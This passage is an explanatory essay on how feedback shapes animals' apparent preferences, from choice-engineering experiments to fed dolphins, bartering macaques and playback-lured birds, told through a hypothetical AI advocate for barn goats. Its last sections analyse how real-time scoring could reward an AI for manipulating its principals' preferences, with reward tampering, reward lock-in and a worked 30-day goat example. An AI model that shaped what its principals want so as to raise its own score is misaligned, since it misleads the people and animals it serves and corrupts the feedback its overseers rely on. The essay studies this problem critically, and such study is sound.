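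The winning entry is the subject of Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Their algorithm relied on the idea that people like regular patterns:

1. At the start, every second choice of the target option won a reward.
2. The interval then grew, so that every third, fourth and finally fifth choice won. Towards the end it became shorter again.
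3. If the participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they had settled on the target again.
4. The algorithm mostly made the other option's rewards available when the participant was likely to choose the target, and left the remainder for the last few trials.

Of the 3,521 people in the competition, 262 faced this algorithm. They chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than twice as often as the alternative. Because they seldom tried the other option, and often found nothing when they did, it seemed worse to them. The people with the least bias collected 28 rewards on average, against 24.6 for the rest of the 262. At one cent per reward, the loss was small, but the strongly biased participants took it while trying to earn as much as they could.

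These people wanted money throughout, and the algorithm changed where they expected to find it. A barn AI could do the same to goats. Suppose it had to open the yard door on half the days the goats asked. It could grant the request on rainy days and refuse it on dry ones. The goats would learn that pressing "yard" led to a wet yard, and the log would show that the AI had granted half their requests.

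It is less clear how well the AI would have to understand goats. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a program that adapted to each choice could get an artificial learner to choose the target 70% of the time if it had an accurate model of how the learner learned, but only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, with the wrong model. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers' account of the results, concludes that quantitative models were the most successful approach. But Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their algorithm, which was based on an intuition about patterns and used no such model, beat every other entry. If intuition is enough, an AI may be able to influence goats' choices without understanding their psychology.

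### The nearest animal experiments

No one appears to have run a competition like this with animals, but in one experiment animals came to choose the smaller of two amounts of food. Kuo and Chiao (2020, *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*) showed young cuttlefish two clear boxes, one with a single live shrimp and the other with two. Untrained cuttlefish usually approached the two shrimps. The researchers then gave 21 cuttlefish a choice between one shrimp and an empty box, and fed them a tiny shrimp each time they chose the box with the shrimp. After six of these rewards in a row, the cuttlefish approached one shrimp more often than two.

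Fullness doesn't explain why the trained cuttlefish preferred one shrimp to two, because cuttlefish that ate six tiny shrimps without making any choices still preferred two. An hour after training, the trained cuttlefish no longer showed a significant preference either way. Kuo and Chiao consider ordinary reinforcement the simplest explanation. The animals never got to eat the shrimps in the boxes, so they may have learned that approaching a single shrimp brought a snack. Someone who saw only the final test would think that the cuttlefish liked small meals, which would suit a keeper who wanted to spend less on shrimp.

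Starlings will give up far more than the people in the competition did. In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015), six starlings chose between an option that gave food 20% of the time and one that gave it 50% of the time. With the 20% option, a signal showed at once whether food would arrive ten seconds later, while with the 50% option the bird had to wait to find out. The birds could do nothing with the information, yet they chose the 20% option 99.9% of the time and so gave up 60% of the food they could have had. Their preference barely changed when the researchers cut that option's chance of giving food to 10%. The birds knew what the signals meant, because when they could choose between them, they mostly picked the one that guaranteed food.

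The researchers explain this by thinking about a predator. Suppose it spends time *s* searching for prey, *t* chasing it and *h* eating it, and catches a proportion *p* of what it chases. If every chase lasts the full time, its rate of return is

*p* / (*s* + *t* + *ph*)

and a higher *p* is always better. But a predator that gives up as soon as the prey has clearly escaped spends the time *t* only on successful chases. Its rate of return is then

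*p* / (*s* + *p*(*t* + *h*))

If the animal leaves out the search time when comparing two options, *s* disappears, *p* cancels, and the result is 1/(*t* + *h*). The informative option then looks as good as a guaranteed meal, however rarely it delivers food. In the wild, learning early that no food is coming saves time, but the starlings had to wait out the ten seconds anyway. When the signal came only just before the outcome, the strong preference disappeared, as this explanation predicts.

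The starling experiment suggests a way to make animals easier to look after, though nobody designed it for that purpose. Some goats might choose a "stay in" button that gave an immediate answer over a "yard" button that left them waiting, even if they got less from staying in.

### How hard will the animal work?

To find out whether grain has changed what the goats want, someone would have to test them in ways that don't depend on the usual buttons and feeder. One approach is to make an option costly and see whether the animal still pays. Economists call demand inelastic when a rise in price hardly reduces the amount that people buy:

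elasticity = percentage change in amount obtained ÷ percentage change in price

Researchers can test how much an animal wants something by making it press a lever, push through a heavy door or use up limited time to get it. Fraser and Matthews describe an experiment in which pigs pressed a plate with their noses for food. As the number of presses required rose from one to 30, the pigs pressed more and kept getting about the same amount. When the reward was contact with another pig, they didn't press enough to make up for the increase, so they got less of it. Researchers can also make an animal choose between two things it wants. In one of Dawkins's experiments, hens wanted litter for dust-bathing about as much as they wanted food after three hours without eating. In another, described in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (1981), Dawkins found that hens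 would enter a cage so small that they could hardly turn round if it had litter on the floor.

The keeper could switch off the feeder and put a weighted gate between the goats' barn and the yard. On some dry days the goats would start inside, and on others outside. If they pushed a much heavier weight to get out than to get in, their presses for "stay in" would be a poor guide to what they wanted.

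The test works badly if the task doesn't suit the reward. In one study, hens had to peck a key to make their cage larger. Hens naturally peck to find food but walk to reach new places, so a weak result might have meant only that they didn't connect pecking with gaining space. An animal may also work for something without foreseeing what comes next. Some nest boxes trap the hen, perhaps for hours without food or water, until a person lets her out. Hens keep going in, but this doesn't show that they accept being trapped, since they may be responding only to the urge to lay.

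The weighted gate also measures how much the goats want the barn now, but not why they want it. Goats that learned to value the barn because of the grain might push just as hard as goats that had always liked it. Pushing the gate could even make the goats value the barn more, since starlings came to prefer signals for food they had worked harder to get.

### When the reward stops or loses its value

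If the feeder stays off and the goats gradually stop pressing "stay in", the grain was probably keeping the presses going. This test, called extinction, is easy to run in a barn, but either result can mislead. The goats might stop pressing "stay in" because they have given up on buttons altogether, so the keeper would also need to watch the "yard" button and the open door. If the presses continue, the goats might like the barn or be pressing from habit.

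Outcome devaluation, which psychologists introduced in the 1980s, tests for habit by making an animal stop wanting its reward. *Investigating habits* describes an early version, in which animals learned to press a lever for food and then received the food with a drug that made them feel sick. When they returned to the lever, animals with moderate training pressed less. The test gives no food, so the animal can't learn anything new from the devalued food and has to act on what it already expects.

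Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used a gentler method. Each mouse pressed a lever to earn a drink, either chocolate or vanilla. After the early stages of training, some mice had two more daily sessions and others had seven. Each mouse was then tested on two days. Before one test it could drink as much as it liked of its own flavour for 45 minutes, and before the other test it could do the same with the other flavour. Mice with less training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, while mice with more training pressed about as much on both days. In a further test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which reset the clock. The mice with more training pressed more than the others, so they got less to drink.

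The same procedure could be used on the goats by feeding them grain before one session and hay before another, with the feeder off both times. The number to look at would be

*G* / (*G* + *H*)

where *G* is the number of "stay in" presses after grain and *H* the number after hay. A score well below 0.5 would suggest that the goats had been asking for grain. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because it could come from a habit or from a real liking for the barn.

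It could also mean that the goats still wanted more grain. In research on human habits, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers can mistake purposeful actions for habits if the reward has not really lost its value. This is a practical problem with goats, because a large meal of grain can make them ill and a safe one may not satisfy them. Long training doesn't always produce a habit either. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that in many studies actions stayed sensitive to the value of their outcome even after extensive training. So a keeper couldn't assume that after a year of pressing, the goats were pressing out of habit.

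### Trying another setting

A change of setting can reveal what an animal has learned. Suppose a rat enters a plus-shaped maze from the south and learns to turn right, into the east arm, for food. If it later starts from the north, it can return to the east arm or turn right again, into the west arm. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, researchers have traditionally treated turning right again as a habit and returning to the same place as a sign of a mental map.

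The keeper could swap the positions of the goats' two buttons. If the goats kept pressing the left button regardless of what it did, that would show they had learned a position. A harder test would be to take them to another barn with a yard but no buttons or feeder, and leave the door open. If they stayed inside in good weather, they would be showing a preference that didn't depend on the original equipment.

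Animals may avoid a new setting just because it is unfamiliar, as the caged hens' first choice shows, so the goats would need several days to explore before the results counted. Small details of the setting may matter too. Fraser and Matthews compare two studies of how much room sows want when giving birth. In one, the sows tended to use the narrowest stall, and in the other they strongly preferred the widest. The narrow stalls in the first study had solid sides and open ends, so the sows may have liked the shelter, or the chance to walk straight through without backing out. Fraser and Matthews recommend repeating an experiment with somewhat different methods before drawing conclusions about a preference.

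Used together, the tests could separate most of the explanations for the goats' presses. If each test worked as intended, one would expect roughly the following:

| Why the goats press "stay in" | Feeder off for several weeks | After a filling meal of grain | Open door in a new barn, once it is familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| They want grain | Presses fade | Presses drop at once | They go out as much as before training |
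| They press from habit | Presses fade, perhaps slowly | Little change | They go out as much as before training |
| The old yard has become strange to them | Presses continue until they know the yard again | Little change | They go out as much as before training |
| They have come to value being indoors | Presses continue | Little change | They go out less than before training |
| They always preferred being indoors | Presses continue | Little change | They stay in as much as before training |

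The last two explanations differ only in how the goats behaved before the feeder arrived. If nobody recorded that, testing the same goats more thoroughly won't show whether their preference was trained, which anyone deciding how much weight to give it would need to know. The locust researchers avoided this problem by training some animals one way and some the other. The equivalent in the barn would be a second, similar herd whose feeder dropped grain after "yard".

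## What does human contact do to the behaviour of wild animals?

Unlike caged finches and barn goats, wild animals can usually get away from whatever is training them, but people still change their behaviour, often without meaning to. An animal may stop fleeing when people come near (habituation) or start approaching them for food (food conditioning). It may also follow a sound that normally signals something useful, such as a good place to nest.

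An AI advocate watching wild animals could mistake a habituated animal's calm for contentment, a begging animal's approach for friendliness, and a lured bird's arrival for a liking for the spot. A baseline is also harder to find in the wild, because people have often lived or worked near a group of animals for years before anyone studies it closely.

### When an animal stops running away

In a 2006 study, Lars Bejder and colleagues compared bottlenose dolphins in two parts of Shark Bay, Western Australia, only one of which had tour boats. Dolphins in the part with tour boats reacted less when a boat approached. This was probably because the dolphins that boats bothered most had left and the rest had never minded much, rather than because the dolphins had become habituated. After a second tour operator started work, the number of dolphins in that part fell by about one in seven, while numbers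 in the quieter part did not fall.

An advocate that averaged the reactions of whichever dolphins were present would have reported that they were growing more comfortable with boats, even if no individual dolphin had changed. To avoid this mistake, the advocate would have to follow known individuals and count the ones that stopped coming.

Some animals seek people out even without food. *A Global Reassessment of Solitary-Sociable Dolphins* describes lone dolphins that interact regularly with swimmers. Food has rarely played a part in how they become sociable, and some have reportedly refused fish offered by people. One, a female called Dave, did not feed while people were in the water with her, and changes in her diving suggested that she was foraging less. Her approaches may have shown that she wanted company, but they would still have been a poor guide to what was good for her.

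### Dolphins that learned to beg

The best long-term record of food conditioning comes from Sarasota Bay in Florida, where biologists have studied the resident bottlenose dolphins since 1970. Christiansen, McHugh and colleagues (2016), in *Food provisioning increases the risk of injury*, used sightings of 1,142 individual dolphins between 1993 and 2014. They counted a dolphin as conditioned from the first time they saw it beg, accept food from people, take bait or catch from a fishing line, scavenge discarded fish, patrol near anglers or feed around crab traps. By that definition, 25 dolphins were conditioned before 1993 and 190, including those that had since died, by the end of 2014.

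Feeding wild dolphins has been illegal in the United States since 1991. A few people do it anyway, but much of the food comes from anglers who throw back undersized fish, as the law requires. These anglers are rewarding dolphins for following boats, though they may think they are only fishing.

Of the 404 dolphins in the analysis of injuries, 75 had been hurt through contact with people. Conditioned dolphins were significantly more likely to have such an injury than unconditioned ones, even after the researchers allowed for age. Over the whole period, they recorded 83 injured dolphins. Fishing gear entangled 57, boats struck 17, and 16 swallowed gear (some had more than one kind of injury). About 35% of the cases ended in death or needed a rescue. The comparison can't prove that begging caused the extra injuries, because a bold dolphin might both beg more and take more risks around boats.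 Conditioning, age and sex together also explained only a small part of the variation. But a causal link is very plausible, because the food is found near hooks, lines and propellers.

Feeding may harm calves as well. *Food-provisioning negatively affects calf survival and female reproductive success in bottlenose dolphins* covers Bunbury in Western Australia, where a visitor centre feeds some of the wild females. The females that the centre often fed also begged more often around boats, and their calves appeared more likely to approach boats and beg.

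Even the conditioned dolphins in Sarasota still spent nearly all their time doing things other than interacting with people. On average, the researchers saw a conditioned dolphin interacting with people in only 3.5% of sightings, and the highest figure for any individual was 10.7%. Of 42 dolphins with enough sightings to show a trend, 24 interacted with people less over the years and 18 did so more. An AI that listened and watched only from fishing piers would see the same animals begging day after day and might conclude that dolphins wanted handouts more than anything else.

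### Monkeys that take phones and sell them back

Around the Uluwatu Temple in Bali, long-tailed macaques steal visitors' belongings and trade them back for food. *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (Leca, Gunst and colleagues, 2021) studies this behaviour, filmed on 273 days in a population of 333 monkeys. A monkey watches a visitor, creeps up, snatches a hat or a pair of glasses and steps aside. A member of the temple staff then offers an egg, a cracker or a small bag of fruit until the monkey lets go of the object.

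The staff don't bother to bargain for everything:

| Stolen object | How often people tried to trade for it |
|---|---|
| Empty containers, such as phone cases and plastic bottles | 8.4% |
| Accessories, such as hairpins and keyrings | 16.3% |
| Hats and scarves | 74.3% |
| Shoes | 75.8% |
| Glasses | 90.6% |
| Phones, cameras and wallets | 98.7% |

Older monkeys seem to have learned which objects are more valuable. The researchers offered 15 monkeys a choice between a hat or shoe, which had middling value, and a phone or pair of glasses, which had high value. The five adults took the more valuable object in 70 of 80 trials, the five subadults in 68, and the five juveniles in 45, which is close to chance. Adults and subadults also held out for more food when they had a valuable object, and were more willing to accept their least favourite food for a hat or shoe.

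Adult macaques choose phones because they want food and have learned how much of it people will give to get their phones back. Someone who saw only the choice test would conclude that they like phones. The juveniles' indifference is the best clue that the preference is learned, although the researchers compared monkeys of different ages and did not follow the same ones as they grew up. Five monkeys per age group is also a small sample, however many trials each one completes.

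The monkeys have trained the staff too. Each trade solves an urgent problem for the visitor and rewards the theft that caused it, so both sides have reason to repeat it. Leca and colleagues say the monkeys have probably passed the practice on for at least 30 years. They describe it as specific to this population, but *Cohort dominance rank and “robbing and bartering” among subadult male long-tailed macaques* notes reports of it elsewhere in Bali, and of stealing by other macaque species in Asia.

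An advocate with a feeder could make the same sort of bargain. If it gave out grain whenever a goat chewed through a cable, because that quickly stopped the chewing, more goats would soon chew cables. The advocate would record a growing demand for grain and a high rate of satisfied requests.

### Bananas at Gombe

Scientists have similarly changed the behaviour of animals they came to study. Jane Goodall began watching chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania in 1960, and within a few years she was giving them bananas at her camp, which made them far easier to observe. She later wrote that the feeding markedly changed their behaviour, with the chimpanzees moving in large groups more often and the adult males becoming more aggressive. In 1974 Richard Wrangham published a study of the artificial feeding of Gombe's chimpanzees and baboons, which Christiansen and colleagues cite as evidence that feeding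 increases aggression within and between species. By then the researchers had sharply reduced the feeding.

Researchers disagree about how much else the bananas explain. From 1974, males of one Gombe chimpanzee community attacked and killed males of a neighbouring community that had split from it. Margaret Power argued in a 1991 book, *The Egalitarians*, that feeding had disrupted a peaceful society and that this kind of violence was a product of the research. If she was right, a famous finding about the nature of chimpanzees partly reflected the effects of feeding them bananas.

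In 2014, Michael Wilson and colleagues tested whether being fed by people makes chimpanzees more likely to kill each other. They pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities across Africa and counted 152 killings, some observed and others inferred or suspected. The number of males and the population density predicted how often a community's members killed, but whether people had ever fed the community did not. The community with the most killings, Ngogo in Uganda, had never received food from researchers.

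This is strong evidence against the idea that feeding makes chimpanzees kill. It doesn't rule out other effects of the bananas, because the comparison was about killings, and the changes Goodall noticed were in how the chimpanzees gathered and squabbled from day to day. Feeding can distort much of their ordinary behaviour without causing them to kill. The researchers could settle the question about killing only because other communities had lived without feeding. Gombe's records alone would not have been enough.

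### Songs in the wrong forest

A sound can change a decision that an animal makes months later, whereas food holds the animal's interest only while it keeps coming. In 2006, Matthew Betts and colleagues picked 54 sites in the White Mountains of New Hampshire that were poor habitat for black-throated blue warblers, small migratory songbirds (*How singing helps warblers find*, 2008). At the end of the breeding season, the researchers played recorded song beside decoy males at some sites. At others, they staged a whole family, with decoys of a female and fledglings and recordings of begging calls. They left the remaining sites alone.

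The following year, male warblers were far more likely to set up territories where they had heard the recordings than at the silent sites. Song with a decoy male worked as well as the whole family. According to Oregon State University, where Betts worked, males were four times more likely to follow the song than their own observations of the habitat. Females turned up only at sites where a male had already settled. Northern Woodlands' *A Song is Worth Five Stars* adds that mostly males in their first breeding season chose unsuitable habitat, even when better places were available.

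Following late song is normally a sensible rule. The researchers checked 60 real territories and found that by 31 July, singing was 5.1 times more likely on those that had produced young than on those that had failed. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.89 to 22.28. Birds tend to abandon a failed site, while successful parents stay and sing near their young. A young male that can't inspect every patch of forest can therefore listen for late song to learn where others bred successfully. Song from the loudspeakers was not a sign of breeding success.

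The warblers presumably still wanted a good place to raise chicks. As in the human choice competition, their expectations about where to find one had changed. But on a map of their territories, they would appear to prefer bad habitat, which would be convenient for a developer who wanted to build on the good habitat.

The effect has limits. When researchers played warbler song in spring instead, just before the birds settled, vegetation mattered most. *Western Bluebirds (Sialia mexicana) Use Public Information for Prospecting* reports that bluebirds still selected for particular habitat features both while exploring and when settling, so playback probably did not trap them in poor places. Those bluebirds live in the same area all year and have time to look around, whereas a migrant has to choose quickly. *Conspecific cues and breeding habitat selection in an endangered woodland warbler* points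 out that late-season cues may be unreliable where habitat quality varies a lot from year to year. Birds in such places might have less reason to trust them.

### Eleven minutes of singing

Playback can also change the behaviour of animals that are only listening. In *Female eavesdropping on male song contests in songbirds* (2002), Mennill, Ratcliffe and Boag investigated whether female black-capped chickadees choose fathers for their chicks partly by overhearing males compete. Mennill, Boag and Ratcliffe give the details in a follow-up, *The reproductive choices of eavesdropping female black-capped chickadees, Poecile atricapillus* (2003).

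Chickadees spend the winter in flocks with a clear order of rank. Researchers worked out the order in 61 Ontario flocks from 8,886 encounters at feeders. In spring they lured males to a loudspeaker and answered each of their songs in one of two ways. The "aggressive" playback started before the male had finished singing and matched his pitch to within 50 hertz. The "submissive" playback came after about a second and a half and was 300 to 400 hertz higher. The contests took place on two mornings at the start of the partner's fertile period and lasted about five and a half minutes on average. The researchers later used DNA to find out who had fathered the chicks.

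| Male's winter rank | Simulated opponent | Males with another male's chick in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| High | Aggressive | 11 of 23 |
| High | Submissive | 1 of 10 |
| Low | Aggressive | 3 of 6 |
| Low | Submissive | 7 of 17 |

Females with high-ranking partners seldom mate with other males. But after about eleven minutes of losing to a loudspeaker, high-ranking males lost paternity about as often as low-ranking ones. Winning had no detectable effect on low-ranking males' paternity with their own partners. However, two females whose high-ranking partners had lost each had chicks with a low-ranking male from her own winter flock, which nobody had recorded in this species before. Both males had beaten a loudspeaker that simulated a submissive rival.

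The groups are small, particularly the group of low-ranking males that faced an aggressive opponent. Mennill and colleagues saw no change in how the losing males behaved afterwards, which suggests that the females judged the contests directly, but the researchers could not rule out a change that they had missed. As with the warblers, the females' taste in males may have stayed the same while their information about the males got worse.

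The loudspeaker was aimed at the males, which makes the result awkward for an advocate. Wild animals live among others that can hear them, so a machine that "talks" to one animal also broadcasts to all of its neighbours. The advocate might monitor the male for signs of distress, find none, and never learn that its broadcasts had altered the parentage of the next generation.

### How training a few animals can change many

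The zoo honeyeaters that learned a wild song taught it to others, and habits can spread among wild animals in much the same way. Among the Sarasota dolphins, the best predictor of whether a dolphin became conditioned was how much time it had spent with conditioned companions over the previous two years. The researchers found no link between conditioning and exposure to boats and fishing gear, although they had only two years of data on that exposure. Records of which animals spend time together cannot fully separate learning from other explanations, such as companions favouring the same feeding ground. Two field experiments separate these better, because the researchers chose what the first animals would learn.

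In the first study, published in 2013, Erica van de Waal, Christèle Borgeaud and Andrew Whiten gave four groups of wild vervet monkeys in South Africa a tray of pink maize and a tray of blue, and made one colour taste bitter. Two groups learned to eat pink and two learned to eat blue. Months later the researchers offered both colours again without the bitter taste. By then 27 infants were old enough to eat maize, and they all ate the same colour as their mothers. Males that moved into a group with the opposite habit generally switched to the local colour, although they had learned from their own experience to avoid it.

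In a study published in 2015, Lucy Aplin and colleagues took two male great tits from each of five local populations in woods near Oxford and taught them to open a puzzle box containing mealworms by sliding its door to one side. In some populations both males learned to push from the left and in others from the right, and either way worked equally well. After the researchers released the males back home, the skill spread to an average of 75% of the local population. More than 400 birds learned to open the boxes, and most used the method that the trained males had brought back. The local habit was still there the following year, even though many of the original birds had died or left.

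Copying alone would spread the skill, but it would not necessarily keep one method dominant. For that it helps if animals conform, meaning that they adopt the commoner habit more often than its share of the population would predict. One simple way to write this is

probability of adopting the commoner habit = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

where *p* is the share of animals that already have the habit and *a* is the strength of conformity. If *a* is 1, animals copy at random, and a habit with a 60% share wins 60% of newcomers. If *a* is 2, it wins 69% of them. Once its share has risen to 69%, it wins 83% of the next newcomers. Whoever trains the first few animals therefore has an outsized influence, because at that point the trained habit is the only one there is to copy. The great tits showed this kind of conformity. With the vervets it is harder to say whether immigrant males followed the majority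 or just ate beside whoever would tolerate them.

Neither experiment required the animals to give up much, since pink maize is as good as blue and the door slides equally easily in either direction. A habit that left animals hungry would probably spread less well, though the dolphins seem to have picked up a dangerous habit from each other.

The vervet infants show why shaping can be hard to detect. Their mothers once had a reason to avoid one colour, but the infants never tasted anything bitter, so a complete record of an infant's own meals would contain no punishment or other sign of training. Similarly, kids in the goat barn might follow their mothers to the "stay in" button. Switching off the feeder might change what the mothers do, but the kids could go on preferring the barn because the herd is there.

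### The argument over whales

Whales learn from one another on a larger scale than vervets or tits. Humpback populations change their songs from year to year and pick up songs from other populations, and clans of sperm whales have their own patterns of clicks. Ryan and Bossert (2024), in *Dr. Doolittle uses AI*, argue that this makes it dangerous to play recorded or artificial whale sounds into the sea. If humpbacks picked up an AI-generated phrase, it could spread from one population to the next. Sperm whales seem to use their clicks to stay together, hunt and look after one another, so a misleading sound might disrupt any of these. It might also frighten whales or send them in the wrong direction, and in the worst case strand them.

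Their objection is to talking back. They support using AI to listen, for instance to warn ships that whales are near.

Some researchers reply that listening will never be enough. In 2023 a team that included Brenda McCowan of the University of California, Davis, described a 20-minute exchange in Alaska with a humpback they called Twain. The team played a recording, made the day before, of a "whup", a call that may announce where a whale is. Twain circled the boat and kept answering until the loudspeaker stopped, then called three more times and swam away. In Nautilus' *Speaking With Whales* (2024), McCowan says she sees no way to work out what whale sounds mean without testing them on whales in the wild. AI may find a pattern, but only a whale's reaction can show whether the pattern matters to whales. David Gruber, who founded the sperm whale project CETI, thinks decoding may be possible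 without playback.

McCowan has the stronger argument about proof. A call that always comes before a dive might mean "dive", or whales might just make it when they are about to dive. Playing the call when no dive is coming is the most direct way to tell. The chickadee experiment worked for the same reason, since males that win singing contests naturally may differ from the losers in many other ways. But the experiment also shows that such a test can do harm. The researchers could measure that harm only because they knew every male in the area and could take DNA from the chicks, and nobody can follow up a whale experiment so thoroughly.

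There is less evidence for the cultural harm. Twain's exchange showed that a loudspeaker could hold one whale's attention for 20 minutes. McCowan doubts that Twain took the loudspeaker for another whale, and there is no evidence that Twain learned anything new from the exchange. Recordings alone failed to teach zoo honeyeaters a wild song but did teach songs to wild Savannah sparrows, so it is hard to predict whether humpbacks would learn from them. Ryan and Bossert's warning matters even if the chance of harm is low, because a song that spread across an ocean could not be recalled. The chance is probably higher for invented sounds than for recorded ones. Frants Jensen of Aarhus University warns in Nautilus that a synthetic call might resemble an alarm, or the voice of a dead relative, without anyone knowing.

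Playback has also saved a whale. In 1985 a humpback swam into San Francisco Bay and got stuck about 70 miles inland. Recordings of killer whales did little to move him, and banging on pipes only got him out of the shallowest water. Rescuers finally lured him back to the ocean with recordings of other humpbacks. The recordings presumably deceived him about where he would find company. Hardly anyone would say this wronged him, because the rescuers wanted him to reach the sea and he plainly needed to.

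### A bird that people call

In parts of Africa, people and wild birds have shaped each other's signals to the benefit of both. The greater honeyguide eats beeswax but has trouble getting into bees' nests. Honey-hunters can smoke out the bees and cut a nest open, but they have trouble finding one. So the bird leads the people to a nest, chattering as it goes, and eats the wax they leave behind.

Hunters call to honeyguides to start a search for bees' nests, and the call differs from place to place. Yao hunters in northern Mozambique use a loud trill followed by a grunt, while Hadza hunters in Tanzania use a melodious whistle. In a study published in 2023, Claire Spottiswoode and Brian Wood played both calls in both places. In Tanzania, honeyguides were more than three times as likely to cooperate when they heard the Hadza whistle as when they heard the Yao call. In Mozambique, they were nearly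 twice as likely to respond to the Yao call. Differences in how well the sounds carried did not explain this, so the birds have probably learned what their local partners sound like. The hunters have good reason to keep using the call that the birds already answer. In an earlier experiment in Mozambique, the chance of finding a bees' nest with a honeyguide's help was 54% with the Yao call and 16% with other sounds.

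This is shaping, but the honeyguides don't need protection from it. A bird that gets no wax can ignore the next call, and the hunters will then find less honey. The hunters also depend on the bird's knowledge of where the nests are, so they would gain nothing by training it to lead them to places that are easier to reach but have no bees. The goats have no such leverage over their keeper, who benefits from "stay in" presses whether or not the presses are reliable.

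Even honeyguides don't always get a fair share. Wood and colleagues reported in 2014 that Hadza hunters often hid, buried or burned the leftover comb, because a hungry bird is more likely to guide them again.

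## Why would an AI's training push it to change the animal it speaks for?

Unlike a honey-hunter with a honeyguide, an AI advocate gains nothing directly from keeping an animal hungry or quiet. If nobody has ordered it to change the animals, the incentive must come from its training feedback, which may reward something that is easier to get from changed animals.

AI researchers first worried about this with human users. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) imagined a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. It could raise them by getting the user hooked on games, because someone who mostly wants to keep playing has predictable wishes, which are easy to satisfy. To study such cases, they built a simulated world in which the distance between two blocks stores the AI's reward. The AI can collect apples, as its designers intend, or push a block to change its recorded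 reward. Similarly, an AI in a barn whose score depends on what the goats ask for could raise its score by changing what they ask for.

### Preferences that can move

Most methods for training AI to follow people's preferences assume that those preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. They extended the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions, so that the AI's actions can alter what the person wants. Applied to the goat barn, their model has five parts:

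- **States**, *s*: the condition of the world, such as the weather and whether the yard door is open.
- **Actions**, *a*: what the AI can do, such as dropping grain, sending the keeper a request or doing nothing.
- **A preference parameter**, *θ*: one value might stand for goats that want the yard and another for goats that want the barn.
- **A transition rule**, *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*): the probability that action *a* leads to the new state *s*′ and the new preferences *θ*′.
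- **A family of reward functions**, one for each value of *θ*: each measures how good a step is for an animal with those preferences.

The standard version has a single reward function, and actions change only the state. In the extended version, the same afternoon indoors can get a high reward under one value of *θ* and none under another. *θ* covers anything that affects how the principal judges a step, including beliefs and emotions, so it can change when goats learn to expect a wet yard, even if they like dry grass just as much as before.

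In this model, an AI influences its principal if the principal's preferences depart from the baseline, which here is the course they would have taken had the AI done nothing. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best under it influences the principal. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which also compares preferences against a baseline, gives the example of a recommender system that promotes whatever people enjoy right now. The system may serve more and more short, exciting videos, and people's attention spans may shrink as a by-product.

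### Which preferences should count?

Once preferences can change, the designers have to choose which ones determine the score. They could judge each day by the preferences held on that day. Over *n* days, this real-time scoring adds up to

*R*(day 1; *θ*₁) + *R*(day 2; *θ*₂) + … + *R*(day *n*; *θ*ₙ)

They could also judge every day by the preferences held at the start:

*R*(day 1; *θ*₁) + *R*(day 2; *θ*₁) + … + *R*(day *n*; *θ*₁)

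Real-time scoring always goes by what the principal wants now, but the AI can affect every *θ* after the first. Recommender systems that learn by trial and error use something close to this scoring, because they count a click when the user clicks. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, who has no interest in conspiracy theories and would hate to acquire one. The AI loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy content, but this also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later showing at 100 points. The AI breaks even at the second step and is ahead from the third step onwards.

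Initial scoring protects Bob only if the designers measured his preferences before he became a conspiracy theorist, because those preferences always give conspiracy content a negative value. If they measured him afterwards, the AI's best policy would be to keep him a conspiracy theorist, and it would earn points for drawing him back in if he lost interest on his own. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It could happen to the goats if a keeper installed the system during a wet week in November, when they wanted to be in the barn. The AI would then earn points for keeping them indoors through June.

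Scoring an AI by the preferences someone starts with doesn't even guarantee that those preferences stay the same. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants most of all to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life if he took it up. An AI that serves his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then hold him to it, however miserable he got.

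### Thirty days in the goat barn

The numbers in this example are invented. Untrained goats press "yard" every morning, and the keeper opens the yard on three days in ten. The AI scores 1 on days when the goats get what they asked for and 0 on other days, so an AI that honestly passes on their requests averages 0.3 a day.

Alternatively, the AI can spend ten days dropping grain whenever a goat presses "stay in". It scores nothing in that time, because the goats still want the yard and the door stays shut. From the eleventh day, the goats ask to stay in. The keeper always agrees, so the AI scores 1 a day.

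| Total over 30 days | Honest service | Shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by each day's requests | 9 | 20 |
| Judged by the original wish for the yard | 9 | 0 |

Under real-time scoring, shaping overtakes honest service after about 14 days. More generally, if the training takes *k* days and the keeper would grant a share *p* of the original requests anyway, shaping wins once the number of days that count is greater than

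*k* / (1 − *p*)

which here is 10 / 0.7, or 14.3. If the keeper opened the yard on nine days in ten, shaping would need more than 100 days to pay off. The incentive to change the goats is therefore strongest where the keeper ignores them most, which is also where they most need an advocate.

Many training methods give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Suppose each day counts for 10% less than the day before, with no fixed end. Shaping then still earns slightly more than honest service, at about 35% of the best possible total compared with 30%. With a discount of 15% a day, shaping falls to about 20% and earns less than honest service.

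If the AI is scored on the goats' original wish to go into the yard, it gains nothing by changing what they want, and it can raise its score only by getting the door opened more often. This is how one would want an advocate to behave. But this scoring requires a record of what the goats wanted before the feeder arrived, and it makes the AI ignore any good reason they might later have for changing their minds.

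Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of the goat result. It applies when there are two possible sets of preferences, actions have predictable effects and the change is irreversible. If the average long-run score after the change is higher than the best average possible without it, real-time scoring creates an influence incentive over any sufficiently long period. Goats fit these conditions only loosely, since their training can wear off if the grain stops, a process called extinction. The AI would therefore have to keep dropping some grain, which wouldn't lower its score unless its designers penalized it for using grain.

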